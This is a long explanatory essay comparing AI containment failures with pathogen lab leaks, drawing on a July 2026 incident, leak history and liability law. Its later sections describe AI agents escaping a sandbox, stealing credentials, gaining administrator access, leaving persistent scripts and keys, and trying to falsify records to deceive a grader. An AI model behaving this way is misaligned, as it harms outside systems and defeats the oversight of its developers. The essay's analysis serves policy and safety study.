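An IBTimes UK headline in August said that AI lab leaks could be harder to contain than COVID-19. The article used the biological comparison to describe speed of spread and largely ignored how the leak had started. The headline also said that experts were urging tougher rules, but the article was written for British businesses, and most of its advice was for companies that an escaped agent might attack. AISI wanted them to treat outside code with suspicion, sign up for a free warning service, discuss security at board level and ask their suppliers for Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security certificate.

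Only 5% of British companies held the certificate, and only 15% reviewed the risks from their suppliers. The article also described a bill before Parliament that would require data centres, outsourced technology providers and critical suppliers to report incidents within 24 hours, with penalties of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These measures may be sensible, but if a virus had escaped from a laboratory, few people would be satisfied with advice that the neighbours should wear better masks. The article makes the lab-leak comparison without discussing the laboratory's duties.

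Joe Borelli's column of 30 August, written for the conservative readers of the Washington Examiner, put more weight on the people doing the research. Borelli, a managing director at the consultancy Chartwell Strategy Group and a former minority leader of the New York City Council, began by admitting that he was not "a science guy". He compared AI to gain-of-function research and focused on Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist whom he accuses of enthusiasm for dangerous experiments. He drew on biology for a story about experts who press on without restraint because they want to see what will happen.

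Borelli wrote that the Hugging Face attack came shortly after the news that Mythos 5 had created fake personas, but AISI disclosed its agents' misbehaviour two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. He also did not mention a difference in funding that matters for policy. The US government funded the research he objects to, so it could restrict that research by withholding money, as a White House order did in July. AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a government that wants to restrain them needs other means.

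Borelli wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents so that the public would not have to rely on companies' goodwill. He wanted to extend an existing presidential order on cyber threats from AI to systems that companies use only internally, which would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. He also asked for "speed limits" and "brakes" on development, and for talks with China, because he thought slowing only American companies would be futile. These are the most detailed demands in any of the 2026 texts that use the lab-leak comparison, but they don't depend on it. In July, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and independent safety testing, and the statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* does not mention viruses.

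Angela Rasmussen's October satire, published in her newsletter, reverses the roles in Borelli's column, which portrays virologists as reckless and AI developers as in danger of becoming like them. Rasmussen's virologists are careful and work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and the joke is that an AI company's conduct would be unthinkable in their laboratories. Her title adapts the proverb about people in glass houses. She also complained about biosecurity "scenarios", which she describes as speculative fiction about pathogens.

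Rasmussen's imagined public demanded outside regulation, but she proposed no law herself. She also counted a wide range of behavior as a leak. Her "Lab 2" brags about viruses too dangerous for most people to know about and then calls a secret council with military contractors, while "Lab 1" announces an unspecified breakthrough. Here she is criticizing secrecy and hype, and that criticism could be justified even if no model had ever left its sandbox. The satire therefore supports a broad distrust of AI companies better than it supports any specific view about containment.

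### Did security researchers coin the phrase?

IBTimes UK's claim that security researchers had begun to call such failures "AI lab leaks" is unsupported, because the article quoted nobody using the phrase. The article also wrongly counted the roughly two days before the agents got in as time inside Hugging Face's live systems.

The security specialists whom reporters quoted by name in July used other comparisons. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, compared the models to "the world's cleverest octopus escape artists" and to Houdini, according to The Straits Times. Two Hindustan Times articles also described an escape. *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* said that the models "broke free from the laboratory", and the headline of *The machine that picked its own lock* said that they broke out of the lab. Both phrases mention the laboratory, but they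 suggest a prisoner breaking out, as in Yudkowsky's exchanges, rather than a container failing, as "leak" does.

The earliest identifiable use of "lab leak" for the Hugging Face attack is the title of the newsletter *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, published on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Somebody may well have used it earlier on a forum or in a meeting. People already called these companies labs, so the joke is an easy one and several people could have thought of it independently.

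### Are AI companies laboratories?

The joke depends on the habit of calling AI companies "labs", which some people in AI safety had been trying to break. In a February post, *Stop calling them labs*, sawyer (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk, to say "AI companies" instead. sawyer argued that "labs" makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sound like harmless groups extending human knowledge. Laboratories do not sell software to hundreds of millions of users, hire large numbers of lobbyists or compete for tens of billions of dollars in investment. Dahlgren, in *From the AI company storybook*, goes further and accuses the leading companies of calling themselves labs because they don't want people to see them as companies.

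Others defended the word "lab", mostly on practical grounds. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, said that "AI lab" distinguishes the few companies that train large models from the many that build products on top of them. sawyer answered that "AI bananas" would do that equally well, and Barnett replied that bananas, unlike labs, have nothing to do with scientific experiments. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind had spent their first years on research with little commercial use, such as training AI to play video games, so the word was reasonable then, and it stuck after the companies changed.

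People outside the forum shared the complaint. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had stopped using "labs" about a year before the post. In February 2026, a commenter quoted Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, repeatedly objecting to the word on a podcast. "They're not labs", he said, because in his view labs belong to universities and these are corporations that want revenue.

Seventeen months before the Hugging Face attack, a commenter named Kat Woods wrote that the word "labs" suggests mad scientists and somebody creating something that escapes, which could help people trying to communicate the risks of AI. sawyer thought this association was too weak, because laboratories that handle pathogens or nuclear weapons have a reputation for danger but a "computer lab" does not, and the plain word "lab" still sounded more harmless than threatening. Another commenter, David Moss, said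 that the question could be tested and guessed that "labs" would make people rate the companies as more responsible and safer.

If Moss is right, the lab-leak comparison awkwardly depends on a word, "lab", that flatters AI companies. Someone who says "lab leak" after an accident may have spent the year making the companies seem trustworthy by calling them "AI labs". The July escapes may also have changed what "lab" suggests, making Woods' association stronger than it was in 2025. There is little evidence for either guess.

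The comparison does not require calling the whole company a lab. sawyer allowed that AI companies have laboratories inside them, and noted that a drug company with a containment laboratory on its premises is still called a pharmaceutical company. The same description fits OpenAI in July 2026. It is a company with customers, investors and lobbyists, and the agents escaped from a place inside it where staff were running dangerous experiments. Saying that an AI company's laboratory leaked keeps the comparison with biology and makes clear that a business owned the laboratory and decided how to run it.

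## What happened in real laboratory leaks, and who was held responsible?

Pathogens have leaked from laboratories many times, and in most of the well-known cases investigators identified the laboratory. Holding anyone responsible has been harder. Of five well-documented leaks between 1978 and 2014, one led to a failed prosecution and two led to senior staff losing their jobs. Some victims received money, but English courts have narrowly limited who can claim it, and similar limits could matter after an AI escape.

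### Five leaks

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in August 1978 and died the next month, the last person known to have died of the disease. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but apparently never entered it. Doctors took about two weeks to recognise an illness that no longer occurred naturally, and the laboratory was then the obvious source. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a poorly maintained service duct between the floors. When the university was tried for breaking health and safety law, expert witnesses disputed the inquiry's conclusion, and the court acquitted the university. How the virus reached Parker is still conjecture, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022).

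Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, died by suicide while Parker was in hospital. Parker's husband received £25,000 in compensation in 1981. Nobody could prove what the Birmingham laboratory had done wrong, which a prosecutor must do to get a conviction. A leak can therefore have a known source without anyone being found guilty.

In April 1979, a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk was preparing anthrax for use in missiles. Staff removed a filter for cleaning, and after a miscommunication spores escaped over the city. Estimates of the deaths start at 66. Manheim and Lewis give more than 100, citing the memoir of Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the Soviet weapons programme. Officials blamed tainted meat, and had a strong reason to lie because an international treaty had banned biological weapons in 1975. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992. Russia gave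 pensions to the victims' families, but there is no record of anyone standing trial.

SARS, a coronavirus disease that attacks the lungs, caused an international epidemic in 2003. After health authorities stopped the epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers in three cities. A student caught it in a level 3 laboratory in Singapore and a researcher caught it in a level 4 laboratory in Taipei, and neither passed it on. In Beijing in 2004, two researchers caught it in a level 2 laboratory and it spread to other people, including one researcher's mother, who died. Manheim and Lewis found some sources that reported six infections outside the laboratory and others that reported eleven.

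The Beijing researchers had been handling virus that their colleagues believed they had inactivated. The public announcement came about four weeks after the first illness. That July, the health ministry punished five officials, and the director of China's disease control centre resigned. This was the heaviest penalty for the people in charge in any of the five cases, and it was imposed by the government that employed them rather than by a court.

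Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. In August 2007 it broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where the Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, and Merial, a private vaccine maker, worked with the virus on the same site. The institute's liquid waste was treated with citric acid, then flowed through old pipes to a final treatment. Staff knew that the acid was not enough, so the pipes needed the strictest containment, but nobody had properly inspected or maintained them. An independent review found that the pipes had very likely leaked. The authorities slaughtered herds at four locations and restricted meat exports for several months.

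Suspicion fell on Pirbright within days, but working out who was responsible there took much longer. Seven farmers who had lost animals to the cull sued the Institute and Merial, along with the government department that had licensed them. In February 2009 the Institute and Merial paid these farmers everything they had claimed, but without the admission of liability the farmers had pressed for. The High Court's *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009), a ruling on the legal costs, quotes their lawyers as saying that each defendant believed any liability belonged to one of the others. The settlement included a confidentiality clause.

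The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the American manual on biosafety, had an accident in June 2014. Staff in a high-containment laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them, checked for growth after a day, saw none, and sent the material to laboratories with weaker precautions. Eight days after the treatment, a scientist noticed bacteria growing. CDC announced the accident six days later and said about 75 staff might have come into contact with live anthrax. None of them fell ill. CDC closed the laboratory and stopped sending material out of its other high-containment laboratories while it reviewed their procedures. The head of the laboratory lost that post and resigned in July.

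The CDC and Beijing accidents both happened because people relaxed their precautions, thinking the pathogen was dead. Manheim and Lewis describe another example from 2004, when researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, tested a vaccine with what they believed was killed anthrax. They learned it was alive when 49 of the 50 mice they injected quickly died.

In four of the five cases, the authorities identified the laboratory within days or weeks. The exception was Sverdlovsk, where the state owned the plant and controlled the investigation. None of the five seems to have ended in a criminal conviction. These leaks are therefore a good precedent for tracing an accident to its source, but not for punishing whoever ran the laboratory.

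### The influenza of 1977

The biggest outbreak on Manheim and Lewis's list has the least clear origin. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had last circulated in the early 1950s reappeared and infected millions of people. Most people over 20 had some immunity from earlier strains, which limited the harm. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action brought the virus back, because it was so similar to the old one. Somebody may have released it deliberately, it may have leaked from weapons research or related work, or a trial of a live vaccine may have infected people by accident. Researchers connected it to vaccine trials only decades later.

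If a vaccine trial was responsible, doctors gave people the virus on purpose, mistakenly believing it was too weak to spread. "Lab leak" would not be quite the right name for that, because no barrier would have failed. No government or institute has accepted responsibility. As with COVID-19, a laboratory that had leaked the virus might not have known it.

### How many leaks there have been

Nobody knows how many leaks there have been, and the two main surveys count different things. Manheim and Lewis found 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016. They included only incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and they counted both accidents and deliberate attacks, some of which were only alleged. They left out suspected exposures that nobody could confirm. Their search was not systematic, and they describe the total as a lower bound. A 2019 review of medical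 journal articles had included only three of the 71. The list also has small errors, such as classing smallpox, a virus, as bacterial.

Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports from 2000 to 2021 and covered less dangerous microbes too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* summarizes their main results as 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. The total combines infections that people caught through laboratory work with escapes of pathogens from laboratories, so it is not a count of leaks into the outside world. The percentages given for escapes alone would fit as few as 16 escapes.

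Sources disagree on the details of even the best-known leaks. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports six SARS escapes in 2003, four of them from one biosafety level 3 laboratory in China. Manheim and Lewis say the Chinese infections happened in 2004, in a biosafety level 2 laboratory.

The causes are uncertain too. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the incidents to procedural errors by staff, which suggests that better training would prevent most of them. But Manheim and Lewis cite an earlier review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, even where staff had followed the standard precautions. The findings may differ because people are more likely to write up an accident when they know what went wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued that explanations of accidents in general can describe only the last step. "Procedural error" may do the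 same, leaving out a budget or deadline that contributed to the error.

Under-reporting is probably the largest problem. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers expect blame, laboratories expect to lose funding, and governments expect embarrassment. They describe an anonymous survey in Belgium that found between 74 and 95 laboratory infections over about five years, including tuberculosis and rabies, in addition to the three on the public record. In the United States, many of the known cases became public because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, demanded universities' records. One of those universities, Texas A&M, later paid a $1 million fine, mainly for failing to report infections and exposures properly. It is one of the few large penalties in this field.

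Canada has required laboratories to report incidents since the middle of the 2010s. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. A country that requires reporting will look worse than one that doesn't, so these figures don't mean that Canadian laboratories are unusually careless. An AI developer that searched its own records harder than its competitors did would also look worse than them.

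### Small risks over many laboratories

A risk that is tiny for one laboratory in one year can be large for many laboratories over many years. Suppose that a laboratory has a probability *p* of at least one staff infection in a year. Its chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. If the years and the laboratories are independent, the chance of avoiding any infection over *n* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one infection is

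1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated from American records that a biosafety level 3 laboratory had about a 0.2% chance of a laboratory-acquired infection each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one infection over 100 laboratory-years is about 18% (1 − 0.998^100). *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that in 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. Fourteen laboratories accumulate 100 laboratory-years in about seven years.

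The formula unrealistically assumes that every laboratory is equally safe and that accidents are independent of each other. Manheim and Lewis describe a University of Chicago laboratory where a researcher died of plague in 2009 and somebody caught anthrax in 2011. If accidents cluster like this, inspectors could reduce total risk more by finding the worst laboratories than by making small improvements everywhere.

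### Why an infection is not an outbreak

The 18% is the chance that somebody in a laboratory gets infected, and most such infections stop with that person. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) note in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, and nobody died or infected anyone else. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) reports nine incidents that led to infection, six of them involving *Salmonella* or *E. coli*.

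Several more things must go wrong before a laboratory infection becomes an outbreak. The microbe must be able to pass from one person to another, which anthrax almost never does. The infected worker must meet people who aren't immune before anybody notices the infection. For the outbreak to keep growing, each case must infect more than one other person on average, despite health officials' efforts to stop it. SARS from the Beijing leak spread to people outside the laboratory and then died out. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* reports that when the Chicago researcher died of plague, 92 people who had been in contact with him took preventive antibiotics. There was no outbreak in that case.

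Luck has also affected how much harm laboratory mistakes cause. In 2004 and 2005, a company making test kits sent laboratories around the world the influenza strain that had caused the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. Manheim and Lewis report that it went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. No infections followed, but few younger people would have had any immunity.

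Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated that research on altered influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, according to a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Dividing these probabilities by 0.2% shows that they assumed between one in twenty and one in two infections would start a pandemic. The table applies the formula to all three rates.

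| Laboratory-years | At least one infection (0.2% a year) | Pandemic, low estimate (0.01% a year) | Pandemic, high estimate (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The American reports don't rule out the high estimate. If half of all infections spread, the chance that none of 11 would spread is about one in 2,000. But the infections that Manheim and Lewis list from American government reports for those years were mostly brucellosis, which people rarely catch from each other, so they are little evidence about a virus altered to spread more easily.

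Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done experiments of this kind, started from the same data and reached a far lower estimate of the risk. He argued that with his laboratory's special precautions, an accident would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. This is hard to believe, because on Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, even a one-in-a-million chance that his precautions added nothing would make a pandemic more likely than that.

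*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. The top of this range equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's high estimate for a single laboratory, so the study is considerably more optimistic than they were. The risk still isn't negligible, given how many people a pandemic could kill. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) similarly argued that research programmes of moderate size would put many lives at risk even on optimistic assumptions.

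These percentages can't be applied to AI, because nobody has a comparable count of AI tests and escapes. The formula still applies, so a developer that runs a hundred thousand tests needs a very low failure rate in each one.

### How courts treat things that escape

Since the 1860s, English law has had a rule about dangerous things that escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a House of Lords case, mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Water broke through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had to pay, although only the engineer and the contractor had been careless. The judges held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". One of them, Lord Cranworth, said that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been". The owner might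 avoid liability if the neighbour was at fault or, perhaps, if the cause was an act of God.

This is strict liability. People have twice sued over escaped foot-and-mouth virus and lost, although the rule seems well suited to laboratories that keep viruses.

The first claim followed a foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright in about 1960, which the claimants blamed on a virus that the research institute there had imported from Africa. The Dairy Site's *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* (2007) recounts that the government closed the cattle markets at Guildford and Farnham, and the auctioneers there sued for their lost profits. Mr Justice Widgery rejected the claim because the institute owed a duty of care only to people whose property the virus might infect, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*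 (1965) reports that he also confined the rule in *Rylands* to the direct consequences of an escape, so it did not help the auctioneers either.

Widgery worried about where liability would stop. According to a summary of *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, he observed that an outbreak can hurt almost every business in a farming area, including hauliers with no animals to move, dairymen short of milk and merchants who sell cattle feed. He added that the size of the consequences must not by itself deprive the auctioneers of their rights.

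The 2007 outbreak produced the second claim. Besides the seven farmers who settled, another seven sued whose animals had never been infected or culled. They had lost money because the government had stopped them from moving or exporting livestock. Some could not sell their animals, some had to pay for extra feed, and some had animals that grew too fat or too old to fetch a good price. In March 2009 Mr Justice Tugendhat dismissed their claims without a trial. His reasoning, as set out in Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary from the barristers who had defended the Institute, went as follows:

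- Most of the losses were purely economic, meaning that the farmers had lost money without suffering damage to their own property, and the law of negligence generally does not cover such losses.
- An animal that had grown too fat might count as damaged property, but the damage was indirect, because the government's restrictions had caused it and not the virus.
- If these farmers could claim, there would be no principled way to turn away hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers.
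- Calling the claim nuisance or relying on *Rylands* made no difference, since the same limits applied, and nothing from Pirbright had reached these farmers' land.

The judge assumed for this decision that the defendants had been negligent, but the farmers still lost because they were not entitled to sue. The defendants then asked the court for a total of £820,000 from the claimants as a first payment towards legal costs, which would make most people hesitate to sue a laboratory.

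Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2009) found the ruling reassuring for liability insurers. FarmingUK's *Landmark court decision* complained that the judges had put policy ahead of justice. Both had a point. Courts need to limit liability, or a single broken pipe could make a laboratory liable for losses across much of the rural economy. But the restrictions covered the whole of Great Britain, while the cull affected four sites, so people who could not claim compensation probably lost far more in total than those who could.

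Judges have also weakened the *Rylands* rule. In *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a House of Lords case, Lord Bingham noted that few claimants, if any, had won by relying on the rule alone in the previous sixty years. Australia's highest court had already merged it into ordinary negligence. Bingham wanted to keep it for a small number of cases in which it seems fair to make someone pay without fault, such as when a large reservoir bursts. Estates Gazette explains that, since *Transco*, the rule applies only if the defendant did something that carries an exceptionally high risk if an escape occurs, and that nobody can use it to claim for personal injury. A farmer could therefore use the rule to claim for infected cattle, but a person who caught smallpox could not use it to claim for the illness.

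Another judge in the case, Lord Hoffmann, suggested asking whether the damage was of a kind that people commonly insure against. *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works* explains that if it was, this is a reason to leave the loss with the victim's insurer. That would weaken the claim of a company that an AI agent had hacked, because companies can buy insurance against hacking. It is also doubtful whether a rule about things escaping from land covers commands sent over a network.

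English cases do not bind American courts, and OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. If a court followed the approach in *D Pride*, Hugging Face would be like the farmers whose herds were infected, since the agents had entered its systems. A business that lost a week's work because Hugging Face had shut something down for repairs would be like the farmers who could not move their cattle, and it would probably get no compensation.

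### Strict liability for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants American courts to hold AI developers strictly liable. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people carry them out carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

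His main argument is that a developer gets the profits from a powerful model while outsiders bear much of the risk, so the developer will take too few precautions unless it expects to pay for the harm. Negligence is hard to prove in AI because even experts disagree about which precautions work. Strict liability doesn't require proof of negligence, and it gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of.

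Strict liability might not have made much difference to a claim over the Hugging Face attack, because a lawyer could have argued negligence from the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw beforehand. It would matter more after an escape that had no such warnings, or one whose warnings the developer had kept to itself. It would not help people in the position of the farmers who lost in *D Pride*, because the need to prove fault was not the obstacle to their claim. So lawmakers who want developers to bear the full cost of an escape would also have to decide who can claim.

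Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, and after the worst of them there might be nobody left to sue. Weil proposes charging developers for those risks early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million. An award of only $10 million would leave out most of the risk the developer took, so Weil would let the court add punitive damages for the rest. He also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with larger amounts for models that have more dangerous capabilities. He was still presenting all three proposals in February 2026, at a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

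These proposals go well beyond existing law. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that he is highly confident in his description of current American law, but that his recommendations are much more controversial. The one-in-ten-thousand figure in the example is also a guess. Estimates of the chance of a pandemic from influenza research differ by a factor of millions even though researchers have decades of accident records, and a jury considering AI would have far less evidence.

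In the main reply, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept that liability has a role, but they think it should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with them about whether liability or regulation should come first.

The history of laboratory leaks gives some support to the reply. Farmers whose animals were culled were paid through liability, but about eighteen months after the Pirbright outbreak. A regulator who had insisted on repairs to the pipes could have prevented the outbreak. But Pirbright was already regulated. The farmers alleged that the department that licensed the site had known the drains were faulty, and if they were right, regulation did not ensure that the drains were fixed. A laboratory that expected to pay for every loss might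 have fixed them without being told.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that liability is limited because it acts only after harm, and considers what other policies would be needed to fill the gaps. In a reply to an online commenter, Weil also conceded that the threat of punitive damages could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore allow these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. In OpenAI's case, this would mean asking whether the cheapest remedy was to repair the package server or to stop training models in ways that encouraged them to test their barriers. Repairing the server would not have made the next model less likely to look for another way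 out.

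## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The lab-leak comparison fits the laboratory better than it fits what escapes. AI developers and virologists both keep something dangerous behind a barrier so that they can study it, and outsiders are at risk if the barrier fails. But unlike a microbe, an AI model may search for a way out, and it can usually be shut down by its developer after an escape.

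The table compares a pathogen's escape with two kinds of AI escape, one in which only the model's actions get out and one in which a copy of its weights also gets out.

| Feature | Pathogen | AI model, actions only | AI model, weights too |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets out | The microbe | Commands, and the files and accounts they create | The model itself |
| Does it copy itself? | Yes, in each new host | No, though agents can pass techniques to each other | Anyone who has the file can copy it; a model might also do so |
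| Does it seek a way out? | No | Sometimes, if getting out seems useful for its task | Not in the best-known case, where a person shared the file |
| How do people notice? | Usually someone falls ill | Monitoring tools, or a search of old records | Someone finds the file or its effects |
| How do they trace it? | Place, contacts and genetic similarity | Server names, stolen credentials and logs | Comparison with the original model |
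| Can anyone recall it? | No, though quarantine, culls and vaccines can end an outbreak | The developer can shut the model down | No |
| What rules bind the laboratory? | Published safety levels, partly backed by law | Mostly the developer's own | Mostly the developer's own |

### Actions and weights

In July 2026 only the model's actions escaped, since OpenAI reports no copy of the model leaving. The attack also ended differently from an outbreak, because a virus would have kept spreading after the experiment was over. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had begun to wind down the day before, when many agents' runs ended.

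On Hugging Face's servers, the agents left behind a script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands. The script was an ordinary program with no model inside it, so it had nothing new to do once the agents stopped. The credentials and keys they left were more dangerous. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging credentials that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Scientific American reports that agents in the UK government's tests also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In this respect an escape is more like anthrax than influenza, because anthrax spores can contaminate a place for years and somebody has to clean them up.

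Use of the message board did spread quickly inside OpenAI. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. This looks a little like contagion, but it could reach only agents that OpenAI had already started, and it stopped when OpenAI stopped them.

Shutting down a model is harder than it sounds, because the developer has to find every copy. OpenAI took nine days after realising what had happened to shut down the last version of its research model, even though everything was on its own computers.

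If the weights had left as well, the comparison with a virus would be much closer. An agent trying to copy itself elsewhere would have to reach the weights, move a very large file out unnoticed, and find computers powerful enough to run it. The July agents had some of the access this might require. They became administrators of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and they held credentials for Hugging Face's accounts with cloud companies, which rent out computers. That doesn't mean they could have copied themselves out, but it makes the gap between the two kinds of escape look narrower than it does in the table. OpenAI has since said it is adding more controls on access to its weights.

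Lawmakers have so far focused on shutting models down. On 23 July two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such a law could help with an escape like the one in July, provided somebody noticed in time. It would not help if a copy of the weights were on a stranger's computers, because the developer couldn't shut that copy down. Virology has no equivalent of a kill switch, so the whole effort there goes into containing the microbe.

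### A container under attack

Biosafety engineers plan for wear, bad luck and human error, because a pathogen does not look for weaknesses in its container. The pipes at Pirbright, for example, failed through neglect. An AI developer has to plan for these problems too, and also for an AI system that might look for weaknesses in its containment.

AI agents and viruses differ in what happens after a repair. A laboratory that mends a pipe can expect the same virus to stay in until something else breaks. After OpenAI staff rebuilt the package server on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents got back on the internet through another flaw in less than two days.

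A good safety record is weaker evidence in AI than in virology. If a virology laboratory has worked for twenty years without a leak, that is decent evidence that its containment works, because viruses don't become more intelligent from one year to the next. AI models do, so a sandbox that held every earlier model may fail against the next one. Unlike virologists, however, developers can have their own models attack the sandbox and report what they find. OpenAI says it is building tools to do this regularly. It is also adding independent layers of network control, so that an agent would have to defeat several at once.

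The difference matters less for the other incidents. Anthropic had left the internet connection on by mistake, and AISI had switched it on deliberately, so neither case involved a model breaking through a barrier. Even at OpenAI, the tendency to attack other systems depended heavily on how staff had set up the test. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. But if they are roughly right, a developer can quickly make the same model far more or less dangerous by changing its instructions and software. Virologists can sometimes weaken a strain, but they have to alter the virus itself to do it.

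AI accidents are in one way easier to detect than lab leaks, because models write down much of their reasoning. Some of the July agents tried to falsify their records, and OpenAI says they were highly explicit about this in their reasoning. It adds that they were mostly trying to deceive the automatic grader, and that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. OpenAI also claims its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for, and its staff had let the run continue after a real alert in June. Anthropic had records of its earliest break-in for about three months before anyone checked them. Evidence of a leaked virus may not exist until somebody falls ill, while evidence of an AI accident may exist from the start, and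 the problem is getting someone to read it and act.

Tracing went well once the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face's investigators had found the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's package server, and the outside account the agents had used for storage. This is better evidence than investigators had for the route of the smallpox virus in Birmingham. But the tracing depended on OpenAI asking, and on both companies having kept the records.

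### Harm without an escape

Virologists almost never intend to release a dangerous pathogen, whereas AI companies build most of their models to sell. The July attack involved both a research model, which was roughly comparable to a dangerous microbe kept for study, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

A developer releases a model deliberately, so no sandbox has failed. The model can still do harm, either because a user wants it to or because it makes a mistake. Better containment would not prevent either. The closest case among laboratory leaks is the 1977 influenza, if it did come from a vaccine trial, because people would have been given the virus deliberately.

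This is probably the comparison's most serious failing as a guide to policy. Someone who thinks of AI risk as a leak will naturally ask for stronger sandboxes, outside inspectors and prompt accident reports. These are sensible requests and would cover the July attack, but they would not help anyone decide when a model is safe enough to sell. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including openly available ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the attack. If so, people will be able to download such a model legally, and keeping OpenAI's copy locked up will protect outsiders less than it does now.

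Commercial pressure also affects the testing. A virology laboratory aims never to let a pathogen out, whereas an AI developer would go bankrupt if it never released a model. The developer therefore tests each model to decide when and how to release it, and the people running the sandbox may be under pressure to finish quickly. A laboratory storing smallpox does not face that pressure in the same form.

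### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who compiled the list of 71 pathogen incidents with Lewis, made the broadest case against comparing AI with biology in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He compared what each danger can attack, what people can do to limit the harm, and what standards exist. He covered biological risks in general, including natural pandemics and weapons, so only some of his points concern accidental escape.

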